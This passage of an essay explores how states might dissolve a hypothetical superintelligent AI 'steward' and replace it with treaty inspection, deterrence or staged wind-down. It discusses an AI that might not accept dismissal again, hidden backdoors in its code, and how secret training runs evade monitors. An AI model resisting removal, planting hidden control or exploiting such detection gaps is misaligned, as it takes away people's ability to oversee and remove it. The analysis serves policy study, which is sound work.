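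The number of shares needed sets the balance between the risk of theft and the risk of loss. Suppose that over some period each custodian has a 10 percent chance of letting a thief get its share and a 10 percent chance of losing it, and that these events are independent.

| Custodians | Shares needed | Chance that thieves get enough shares | Chance that too few shares survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
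| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Suppose that a stolen steward would do ten times as much harm as a needed restart would do good. If any two of three shares open the file, keeping the weights is worthwhile only if the states think there is at least a 29 percent chance that they will need a restart. That threshold falls to 9 percent if the file needs three of five shares, and to about 1 percent if it needs all three of three.

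These numbers favor requiring all three shares, but they leave out the custodians' motives. If the emergency is that one bloc has begun to build a rival AI, that bloc will refuse to use its share. If any two shares are enough, the other two blocs can restart the steward without that bloc, but any two blocs could also restart it to rule the third. The states could give two extra shares to groups of small countries and require three of the five. No two blocs could then restart the steward by themselves, and no single bloc could veto a restart.

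None of this helps if somebody copied the weights while the steward was in office, when its machines held them in usable form. The danger returns with every restart, because the custodians have to decrypt the file and whoever guards the machines can then copy it.

### The Soviet arsenal

The best precedent for dividing such an inheritance is the break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991, which left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The table shows the Arms Control Association's warhead estimates for the three states other than Russia, from *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. Strategic warheads go on long-range missiles and bombers, and tactical warheads go on short-range battlefield weapons.

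| State | Strategic warheads | Tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | 2,275 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | Uncertain |
| Belarus | 100 | 725 |

Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, with 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. It could not fire the missiles, because the launch codes were in Moscow. When Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December 1991, control of the codes passed to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Five days later the former Soviet republics agreed that Yeltsin would decide on any use of the weapons with the consent of the leaders of the other three nuclear states. This gave Ukraine a political veto, but in practice it controlled only the bases.

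Ukraine might have gained more control in time. Its factories built long-range missiles and guidance systems, so its engineers might have found a way around the codes, though analysts disagreed about how long that would take. But it had no industry for making or servicing warheads, which deteriorate without maintenance.

The tactical weapons were the easiest to move or steal, and Russia had collected all of them by May 1992. The long-range weapons took longer, partly because they were covered by START, a reduction treaty that the United States had signed on 31 July 1991 with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. On 23 May 1992 Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol. Under its first article, which Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol (1992)* reproduces, all four former Soviet states took on the Soviet Union's obligations under START. Belarus,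 Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, which left Russia as the only one of the four that would keep them.

Ukraine then bargained over the terms for giving up the weapons. Its parliament claimed ownership of them in July 1993 and attached a list of conditions to START that November. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents settled most of the terms. Russia would supply Ukraine's nuclear power stations with fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, as compensation for the uranium in the warheads. The United States would advance Russia $60 million towards this and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle the missiles.

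The last piece was the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, signed by the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States and the British prime minister. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar assurances.

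Ukraine had returned all its warheads to Russia by 1996 and gave up the last of its strategic missiles, bombers and silos in 2001, according to the Arms Control Association. Belarus and Kazakhstan met their START obligations in late 1996.

### Paying for the dismantling

Much of the money came from the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. A law of December 1991 let the US Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, and the programme cost several billion dollars over the next two decades. It paid for guards, transport, storage and cutting up missiles. By the programme's own count, it helped to deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013. In a separate operation in 1994, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected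 factory in Kazakhstan.

Knowledge was a harder problem, because thousands of weapons scientists had suddenly lost most of their income. In 1992 Russian police stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union agreed that year to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons scientists for civilian research in their own institutes. A similar centre soon opened in Kyiv, and together the two supported tens of thousands of people. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have sold their skills, so the centres' effect is uncertain, but the grants were cheap compared with the weapons. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

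Some material did go missing. In 1992 investigators caught an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, who had taken home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. Ukraine admitted in 2005 that smugglers had sold 18 of its nuclear-capable cruise missiles, without warheads, to Iran and China a few years earlier. There is no confirmed theft of a complete warhead.

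### What became of the promise to Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine, the United States and Britain called both a breach of the Budapest Memorandum. When the signatories tried to hold the promised consultations in March 2014, the Russian foreign minister stayed away. Vladimir Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. Russian officials later said that their country had only promised not to use nuclear weapons, although the text plainly contains other commitments.

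Ukraine and its Western partners disagreed about what the promise had required. The English text uses the word "assurances", which American negotiators chose because "guarantee" would have implied a duty to fight. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for guarantees. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and weapons but sent no troops.

Many Ukrainians now regret giving up the nuclear arsenal, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a deterrent against Russia. It is hard to say whether a deterrent would have prevented the war. Ukraine would first have needed working launch control and a warhead industry, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine had either. The United States would probably have withheld money Ukraine needed in the 1990s.

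A small state in the invented case would face a similar choice if the others asked it to give up a data centre the steward had built there. Ukraine received the fuel and money within a few years, but the promise about its borders was not seriously tested for twenty. The small state would be wise to ask for as much as possible in advance, and for a stake in the inspectorate, which is harder to withdraw than a promise.

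A steward's inheritance would be harder to settle than the Soviet Union's. Russia already had the launch codes, most of the warheads and the laboratories, so receiving the rest barely changed the balance of power. None of the three blocs has a comparable advantage, and giving the weights to any one of them would change the balance completely. A rich outsider was also willing to pay for the removal of the Soviet weapons, whereas all the rich states in the invented case are heirs. The Lisbon settlement dealt with objects that inspectors could count, and the steward's closest equivalents are its chips and robots. The weights are more like the scientists' knowledge. The centres tried to make selling that knowledge less tempting, without ever trying to confiscate it. The states could do the same by paying the steward's former operators well to stay where they are.

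### Services that stop with the steward

A bloc can seize a power station, but the electricity supply may stop before anyone learns how to run it. Operators have to match supply and demand on a grid from second to second. If the steward did this and nothing replaces it, the frequency of the current drifts, automatic switches disconnect generators to protect them, and a region can lose power within minutes. Engineers then have to carry out a *black start*, in which they start a few stations that don't need outside power, often hydroelectric ones, and reconnect lines and customers in small steps so that the grid doesn't fail again. Practised crews may need hours or days, and engineers who have only read about the procedure would probably need longer.

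Failures in disease surveillance are harder to notice. When the steward stops, its warnings stop too, and at first no one can tell whether there are no outbreaks or no one is monitoring for them. The gap might become obvious only when hospitals fill up.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the European Union's AI Act already requires some AI systems to include a means of safe deactivation, but doubts that such measures would work well in practice. Even after a safe shutdown, somebody would still have to run the hospitals. Before it goes, the steward could help by writing ordinary control software, which people could copy freely and run without breaking the ban. But even software that works perfectly at first would need changes when, for example, a new kind of power station joins the grid, and engineers may not understand code that a superintelligence wrote. The blocs might also suspect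 that the code contains a hidden way for one of them, or the steward itself, to take control.

Whoever controls a service that others depend on also has leverage over them. If one bloc inherits the control rooms for a grid that crosses its borders, it can threaten a neighbour with blackouts without sending soldiers. This risk is one of the strongest reasons for dividing services by country, even where a shared system would be cheaper to run.

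### Whether people could take the work back

Some of the best evidence on whether people lose a skill when a machine shares the work comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examines how doctors who use such a tool perform without it. The study covers four Polish centres that introduced the tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

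The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of the 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained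 after adjustment. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had partly been luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not drop. Even so, it is a little worrying that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients when they used the AI, which is no better than their rate before it arrived.

Newer studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they lost it. The experienced doctors found polyps (growths of any type) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they had the tool and 27.2 percent after they lost it. For the inexperienced doctors,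 the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, and the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden one. In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital with an AI tool in half its rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without it.

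Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. The Norwegian study is closer to dissolution, which removes the steward altogether. If the Polish result is real, regular days without the tool were not enough to keep the doctors sharp, and a charter that required only occasional drills without the steward might not preserve much skill either. In a review of the medical evidence, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal from a single study, which seems fair.

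Experiments outside medicine show quicker effects on easier tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let a randomly chosen group use a chatbot, and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, that group solved 57 percent of the last three problems, against 74 percent for people who never had the chatbot, and skipped more of them. A second experiment, which used a pretest to make the groups more comparable, found a smaller gap, with 71 percent against 77 percent, and no significant difference in skipping. People who asked the chatbot for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the unaided group, though participants chose how to use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles.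 People who had used AI got 3.42 items right a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but again weaker players may have been the ones who asked for help.

These experiments lasted minutes and the participants lost nothing by giving up, so they are a poor guide to how an engineer would act when trying to restore power to a city. They do suggest that the way people use a machine matters, and in surgery, training with AI can even improve later work without it. According to *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who learned to stitch kidney wounds with an AI showing them an expert's movements still outperformed a control group when they worked without it.

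All this research concerns people who learned a skill before or while they used the machine. Most such people would have retired by the time the steward was dissolved, like the engineers who once trained large models. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught them. After thirty years, never-skilling would be the bigger problem in any control room where the steward did everything. A fading effect like the Norwegian one would not help there, because the staff would have no old skill to recover.

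Some countries would also lose more than others. A country that had kept running its own hospitals and power stations, with the steward as an adviser, would still have people who knew the work. A country that had let the steward run them, perhaps because it was poor and the service was free, would immediately need foreign engineers, most likely from the blocs.

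## What could take the steward's place

For thirty years, the steward in the invented case has found and stopped every attempt to build a rival superintelligence, which no government has ever managed to do. A successor has to meet four requirements. It must detect a rival project early enough to act. It must be able to stop the project, even one backed by a strong bloc. Enough states must accept its authority for it to survive the first serious dispute. And people must be able to remove it, since otherwise it would be another permanent ruler.

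These requirements conflict. A successor that could overpower any bloc could probably also defeat an attempt to remove it, and one that any bloc can dismiss will struggle to restrain that bloc. Five arrangements could fill the role. Most were proposed for today's world, which has no steward, so any judgment of how well they would fit the invented case is an inference.

### A relaunched or new steward

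The states could restart the old steward from its stored weights, as Goertzel suggested for his AI Nanny, or train a new one under a better charter. The old steward is the only candidate with a track record, having found hidden data centres for thirty years and accepted a vote to dismiss it. Short breakout times would be much less of a problem for it than for human inspectors.

States that had come to fear the steward would hardly consider restarting it except in an emergency, and for states that wanted to govern themselves, a restart would undo the vote to dissolve the steward. States could limit the second term to, for example, ten years, but people would lose more of the skills they needed to manage alone, and a renewal would look even more sensible than the last one.

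A new steward would have no track record, and building it would take the kind of training run that suppression is meant to stop. A bloc that hosted the project would be close to having a superintelligence of its own. A joint project might solve this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a single global AI project as a condition for relaxing a treaty, because developers who no longer had to race each other could spend more on safety. But the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and it could become powerful compared with any state that took part. Any state whose membership was required could also block the project by staying out. In the invented case, all three blocs would insist on joining, so each of them could block it.

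### An AI that only suppresses rivals

The states could instead narrow the steward's role to something like that of the Future of Life Institute's Gatekeeper. People who objected to being governed by a machine would get most of what they voted for, and the states would keep an enforcer that works.

But a narrow job can require broad powers. To find a hidden data centre, the AI has to examine the electricity use, shipments, messages and payments of anyone who might be hiding one. To close a site that an army is guarding, it has to be able to defeat the army. A charter can forbid the AI to use these abilities for anything else, but the AI would still have them.

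One way to reduce the danger is to let the AI detect projects and leave people to stop them. The AI would then need no weapons, and it might not need to be a superintelligence. A specialised model that searches satellite images, chip sales and power records for anomalies could be quite limited and still very useful. The blocs would have to trust its alerts, and they would worry more when it raised none, because a bloc that had tampered with the model would look just like one with nothing to hide. Each bloc could lower that risk by running its own detector. A limited detector might also miss a project that the old steward would probably have caught, if the project's engineers had studied how the detector works.

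### An international agency under a treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a detailed design for a human successor to the steward in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out fifteen articles under which states would forbid developing superintelligence and check one another's compliance. The design is meant for today's world, with the United States and China in the lead. In the invented case, the three blocs would take their place.

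An Executive Council, at first with only those two countries as members, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body would propose the detailed limits and collect evidence. Its head could change a limit at once when waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Any Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

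States would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, required. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only approved techniques and get the agreement of on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 operations, because people have already downloaded many powerful models and nobody can take those copies back.

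The limits on operations depend on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, states would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites that inspectors can visit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close, and so would any site where inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, two years to reach 10^24, and 2,000 years to reach the 10^27 that the earlier breakout example assumed for a superintelligence.

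That margin would shrink if research went on. According to the draft, inspectors would have to cut the cluster limit to a third each year to keep up with the historical rate of progress in methods. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to a fifth of one chip after four years, which by MIRI's figures is roughly the power of one home computer. States would therefore restrict research into more efficient chips, training across several sites and better methods for training general-purpose models, but not narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, they would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, a small enough group to keep track of.

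If a state suspected another of cheating, the accused state would have five days to explain itself. The Council could order an inspection, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the evidence was credible, any state in the treaty could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which begin with sanctions and can escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on the suspected project. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop, and it could not annex territory.

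Those rules have a large gap because inspections need the Council's consensus, which lets a Council member block an inspection of its own sites. In the invented case each bloc would have that veto, and the other two would have to rely on their own spies and, in the end, on their own missiles. Under the draft's plan, the United States and China would verify compliance independently, and the draft describes the threat of force as core to the agreement. The treaty can govern a small state through its agency, but it restrains a bloc mostly through deterrence.

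A state could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others could still attack it later if it tried to build a superintelligence. A small state might comply, but a powerful bloc that had decided to race would surely refuse to give up the chips it needed, much as North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and went on to test a bomb despite the threat of sanctions.

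Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long and members need enough time to stay ahead of an outsider who starts building. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could build a frontier AI. Nearly every state signed the steward's charter, so by this reasoning its successor might not need a right to withdraw. But a bloc that cannot leave lawfully may cheat. Four months is also about as long as the 116-day training run in the earlier breakout example, so a bloc that secretly started training on the day it gave notice could be nearly finished when it left.

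The draft has no end date. It suggests that states might lift the limits once researchers have reliably solved alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, controls on misuse are strong, and a single monitored project is ready to proceed with due caution. Finke surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and finds that none defines when its purpose has been achieved and it can end. Instead, they mostly cover early withdrawal by individual members.

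Finke's own proposal is a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out what would make AI development safe enough to resume. If the members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse. Nobody would have to define safety at the start. But the agreement has the same problem as a steward that expires on a known date, and Finke admits that companies confident that the limits would end could use the time to prepare. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of fleets, is a warning. Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934, and a naval arms race followed when the limits ended in 1936.

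The best argument for a treaty agency is that people would run it, several powers would share control, and its members could amend the rules without asking a superintelligence. The agency would also inherit a register of almost all chips from a steward that had suppressed rivals for thirty years, if the register reached it intact. The draft could not assume such a register, and it devotes a whole appendix to finding chips that owners might hide.

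The agency would find it harder to inherit the steward's acceptance. Small states could attend review conferences every three years and suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. A small state that voted to end the steward's mandate in order to govern itself might not welcome a committee of three blocs. Its citizens might also object to new records on researchers and chip owners, which an authoritarian government could abuse. The draft argues that a race is worse for freedom, because it could put a superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That is a fair reason to prefer the agency to a race, but it gives voters little reason to prefer the agency to keeping a limited AI.

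MIRI's team says the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, that advances in AI could weaken it, and that there is no political will for it yet. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 repeats all three statements. After a steward is dissolved, political will might be easier to find, since states would already have lived under a ban. But it would be harder to make the treaty technically sufficient, because thirty years of allowed chip production or research could leave the blocs much closer to a superintelligence than anyone is now.

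### Mutual deterrence

Under mutual deterrence, each bloc watches the others and threatens to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, and no agency takes over suppression from the steward. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's bid for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not the state keeps control of its AI. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, first with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They think such sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

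They also think that, to keep the situation stable, states should tell one another in advance which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance. If all of this held, no state would dare to make such a bid. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence also has the benefit of slowing both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

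Deterrence needs no joint institution or consent from the cheater, and it leaves no ruler to remove. Its critics mostly doubt that the threat would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies one difficulty. A state has to see a project before it can threaten it, and outsiders may see a data centre without knowing how far the project has progressed.

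A bloc that watches from outside will also suspect innocent sites. Suppose that one large data centre in a thousand hides a forbidden run, and that a bloc's spies flag 95 percent of the guilty sites and 2 percent of the innocent ones. Then 21 of every 22 flagged sites are innocent. Inspectors could visit all 22. A bloc that has only missiles must either bomb sites that are almost certainly harmless or wait for better evidence. A rival that knows this may expect it to wait.

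*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what a regime built on the threat of sabotage requires. States need red lines that others can monitor, the ability to carry out the threat and the will to do it. The security of AI projects has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. The paper also raises the question of whether states could sabotage one another repeatedly, which they would have to do if developers kept backup copies.

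Security after a steward could easily fall outside that range. If the steward had hardened every important network against intrusion, quiet sabotage would no longer work, and blocs could stop a project only by destroying it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a regime that depends on missile strikes alone would be dangerously unstable. Having three blocs instead of two adds another problem. If one cheats, each of the other two would prefer that the other attack, because only the attacker suffers the retaliation but both benefit.

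The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because a nuclear state promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while a state under MAIM has to strike first, on its best guess about a rival's progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the scheme as a basis for stability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make those threats a source of stability. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid such threats altogether, but it does not show that the threats would succeed.

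Both sides may be right about the invented case. The three blocs would almost certainly threaten one another after the steward was dissolved. Those threats would probably deter a slow, visible project near a border, but they would do much less to deter a short training run in a well-protected data centre that also serves hospitals.

### No successor

The states could also let the ban end and allow AI to spread. Supporters expect many AIs of similar strength to keep one another in check, much as companies and countries do now. Goertzel, who once wanted a Nanny, now prefers decentralised development. This approach would leave no enforcer to capture and no need for surveillance of researchers. Small states could have powerful AI of their own instead of depending on the blocs.

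MIRI's team expects some new technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour attackers permanently. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers may get strong AI before defenders have repaired every important system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the spread of AI with expert skill in hacking or virology to make large attacks easier for small groups. A steward could have reduced attackers' advantage by securing networks and stockpiling vaccines before it left.

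Spreading today's kind of AI would also not spread superintelligence, because nobody would have a superintelligence to share after the steward had gone. Several superintelligences could balance one another only if several developers finished at about the same time, and the first to finish would have a strong reason to stop the others. The most likely result of having no successor may therefore be a single ruler that nobody chose. If a balance did form, it would be very hard to undo, since nobody can recall an AI whose weights thousands of people have copied.

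### Whether every successor must be another steward

These five possibilities invite an argument that the problem has no solution:

1. To prevent a renewed race, a successor must be able to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, including the strongest bloc.
2. Anything that can stop the strongest bloc can impose its will on everybody, so it is another steward.
3. If the successor can't stop the strongest bloc, that bloc will start building and the others will follow.
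4. Dissolving a steward therefore either replaces it with another steward or restarts the race.

The argument is a regress, because each steward would need another one to follow it. It first goes wrong at step 2, which treats the power to prevent one activity as power over everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear sites but cannot tax anyone or write traffic laws. An agency that prevents people from building a superintelligence could have similarly narrow powers, as long as building one takes thousands of specialised chips from a few factories. Its power would be less narrow if the same chips ran hospitals and banks, because it could then influence much else by threatening to close data centres.

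Step 2 also assumes that one body holds the power. MIRI's team mentions chips that work only while several governments keep approving them, and switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. With such locks, two blocs could stop a third without an army by refusing approval, but they couldn't order it to do anything else. The locks need new chips or modified old ones, which the steward could have required for years before its dissolution. They would fail against a bloc that made its own chips in secret, and a bloc might use them against another in an unrelated dispute.

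Monitoring for secret projects, which the steward did alone, is even easier to share. If one bloc has a 20 percent chance each month of noticing a secret project, two such blocs watching independently have a 36 percent chance that at least one will notice it.

Step 3 fails when breakout takes long enough, because an inspectorate far weaker than the steward can still succeed if it has years to notice a project. Suppose inspectors have a fixed chance of detecting the project each month, and governments then need three months to agree on a response and shut it down. The table shows the chance that they stop the project before it finishes, for the 116-day and 3.2-year training runs in the breakout example and for two round-number durations.

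| Breakout time | 5% chance of detection a month | 20% a month | 50% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 days | 4% | 17% | 43% |
| 1 year | 37% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 3.2 years | 83% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 years | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Poor inspectors facing a 3.2-year project do almost twice as well as excellent ones facing a 116-day project. If the project takes less than three months, governments are too slow for any amount of vigilance to help. A ten-year project is plausible, since MIRI's team estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states scrapped existing AI chips and closed the industry that makes them. The team did not propose these measures, because it wanted people to keep using current AI.

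The calculation overstates the inspectors' chances in one respect. A site that has stayed hidden for a year is probably well hidden, so its chance of discovery in the next month is lower than it was at the start. Even if inspectors had an 83 percent chance of stopping each attempt, there would be about a 60 percent chance that at least one got through if five blocs or companies each tried once. A weak inspectorate therefore also has to deter most people from trying to cheat.

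The regress argument is correct when breakout is fast. If someone has kept a copy of the old steward's weights and has the chips to run it, breakout takes days, and only another superintelligence could respond in time. The argument is also correct if the steward let computing power and methods improve freely for thirty years and a bloc can build a superintelligence in two weeks. If the steward limited improvements in both computing power and methods, people could plausibly do the steward's work themselves.

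### The five compared

The table applies the four requirements to the invented case.

| Successor | Detects a rival project | Stops a bloc | Acceptance | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaunched steward | Yes, on its record | Yes | Poor soon after the vote | It accepted dismissal once and might not again |
| AI limited to suppression | Yes, if it keeps its access to data | Yes, if it keeps its powers of force | Fair, for a limited term | Possible if people can still do the work without it |
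| Treaty agency | Large sites well, small sites and research poorly | Only if other blocs act | Fair among the blocs, weaker among small states | Members can amend or leave |
| Mutual deterrence | Large sites well, progress inside them poorly | Perhaps, for months at a time | Needs little consent, but each crisis tests it | No ruler to remove |
| No successor | No | No | Good at first | Nobody can recall the AIs |

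On these grounds, a treaty agency is the best choice if breakout would take years, because it is the only candidate that is likely to stop a rival project and that people can reliably dismiss. It would need deterrence behind it to restrain the blocs, and it could use limited AI detectors. In the invented case, however, running AI stayed legal for thirty years, so the blocs probably own many chips and breakout could take only weeks. The agency would then fail, and the states would do better to keep an AI limited to suppressing rival projects until they had reduced the stock of chips.

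Combining the candidates creates conflicts. Stored weights would let the states relaunch the steward if the agency failed, but stealing them would also be the fastest way to achieve breakout. Deterrence requires data centres that rivals can destroy, but a country whose hospitals run on those data centres will want to protect them. The blocs could resolve this second conflict by moving essential services to small computers that no rival needs to threaten, though the move would take years and would have to begin while the steward was still in office.

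## Winding the steward down in stages

In a *staged wind-down*, the states dissolve the steward in steps, taking each one only after testing whether its successor can do the work. In the invented case, breakout could take only weeks, which is too fast for a new agency to catch. The steward would therefore stay in office for years after the vote while the states cut the stock of chips and trained its replacements.

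### A timetable for the invented case

The timetable below covers about twelve years. It assumes that the states choose a treaty agency with limited AI detectors as the successor and that the steward cooperates throughout. The stage lengths and pass marks are illustrative, since nobody has run such a test.

| Stage | Years | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1 | Inspectors check 300 large electricity users at random and find no undeclared chips | The steward corrects its list and the inspectors draw a new sample |
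| Agency works alongside the steward | 2–5 | The agency finds 18 of 20 decoy training sites by itself, and engineers put breakout time above three years | The stage lasts another year and the states cut the chip stock further |
| Transfer of services | 4–7 | Local staff run each service for a year and restart it after a planned shutdown | The steward takes back that service in that country |
| Rehearsed suspensions | 8–9 | The steward goes silent for a day, a week and finally a month without a serious failure | The steward resumes work, and the states repeat the last pause that went well |
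| Transfer of suppression | 10–11 | The agency inspects a sensitive site in every bloc and closes decoy sites while the steward only watches | The steward enforces the ban for one more year |
| Final switch-off | 12 | The agency passes a last round of decoys, and a monthly draw then picks the day | The draws stop and the states vote within six months on what to do |

The inventory lists everything the steward would leave behind and records what each item depends on. Without that record, the states might close a data centre to reduce the chip stock and accidentally cut off outbreak warnings that came from the same building. If 1 percent of large electricity users had hidden chips, inspecting a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5 percent of the time. Random sampling is a poor way to find a single hidden site, though, and one site might be enough for a determined bloc.

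While the agency works alongside the steward, it should file its findings before it sees the steward's, or its staff will learn to copy the answers. The steward and some small states would build the decoy sites used to test the agency, because a bloc that built them would learn which hiding places work. An agency that finds only about 72 percent of sites in the long run could still find 18 of 20 decoys by luck.

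The requirement of a three-year breakout time would be painful to meet, because states can destroy chips but can't undo thirty years of improvements in training methods. If those methods are ten times more efficient, as in the earlier breakout example, a bloc would have to be cut to about 1,000 chips for the assumed training run to take 3.2 years. That is 1% of the 100,000 it might own at the start. Hospitals and power grids may be using many of the chips to be removed, so engineers would have to move these services to ordinary software during the cuts.

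Services can go back to people country by country, starting where local staff have kept some of their skills. Suspending the steward comes next, because it shows whether people have taken over or are still quietly relying on it. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that does something similar on a small scale. It switches off the company's own servers at random, which forces engineers to build services that can survive a failure.

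Any pause in the steward's operation has to be much shorter than the breakout time, which is how long a bloc would need to build a rival AI. If that time is 12 days, a bloc could finish one during a month-long pause. If it is three years, a month gives a bloc that cheats less than 3 percent of the time it needs, and the steward can examine the records when it returns. The states could announce in advance a window of several weeks in which the pause will fall, without naming the day, so that hospitals can prepare.

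### Whether to hand over suppression last

The timetable has the steward hand over the job of suppressing rival superintelligences near the end, because mistakes there are the hardest to correct. If local engineers lose control of a grid, a region loses power for a day or two and the steward takes the grid back. If the agency responsible for suppression misses a training run and a bloc completes a superintelligence, the steward may no longer be able to undo the mistake. Waiting also gives the agency years of practice and the states time to reduce the stock of chips. Handing over services first lets people dismiss the steward without blackouts, so they depend less on its goodwill.

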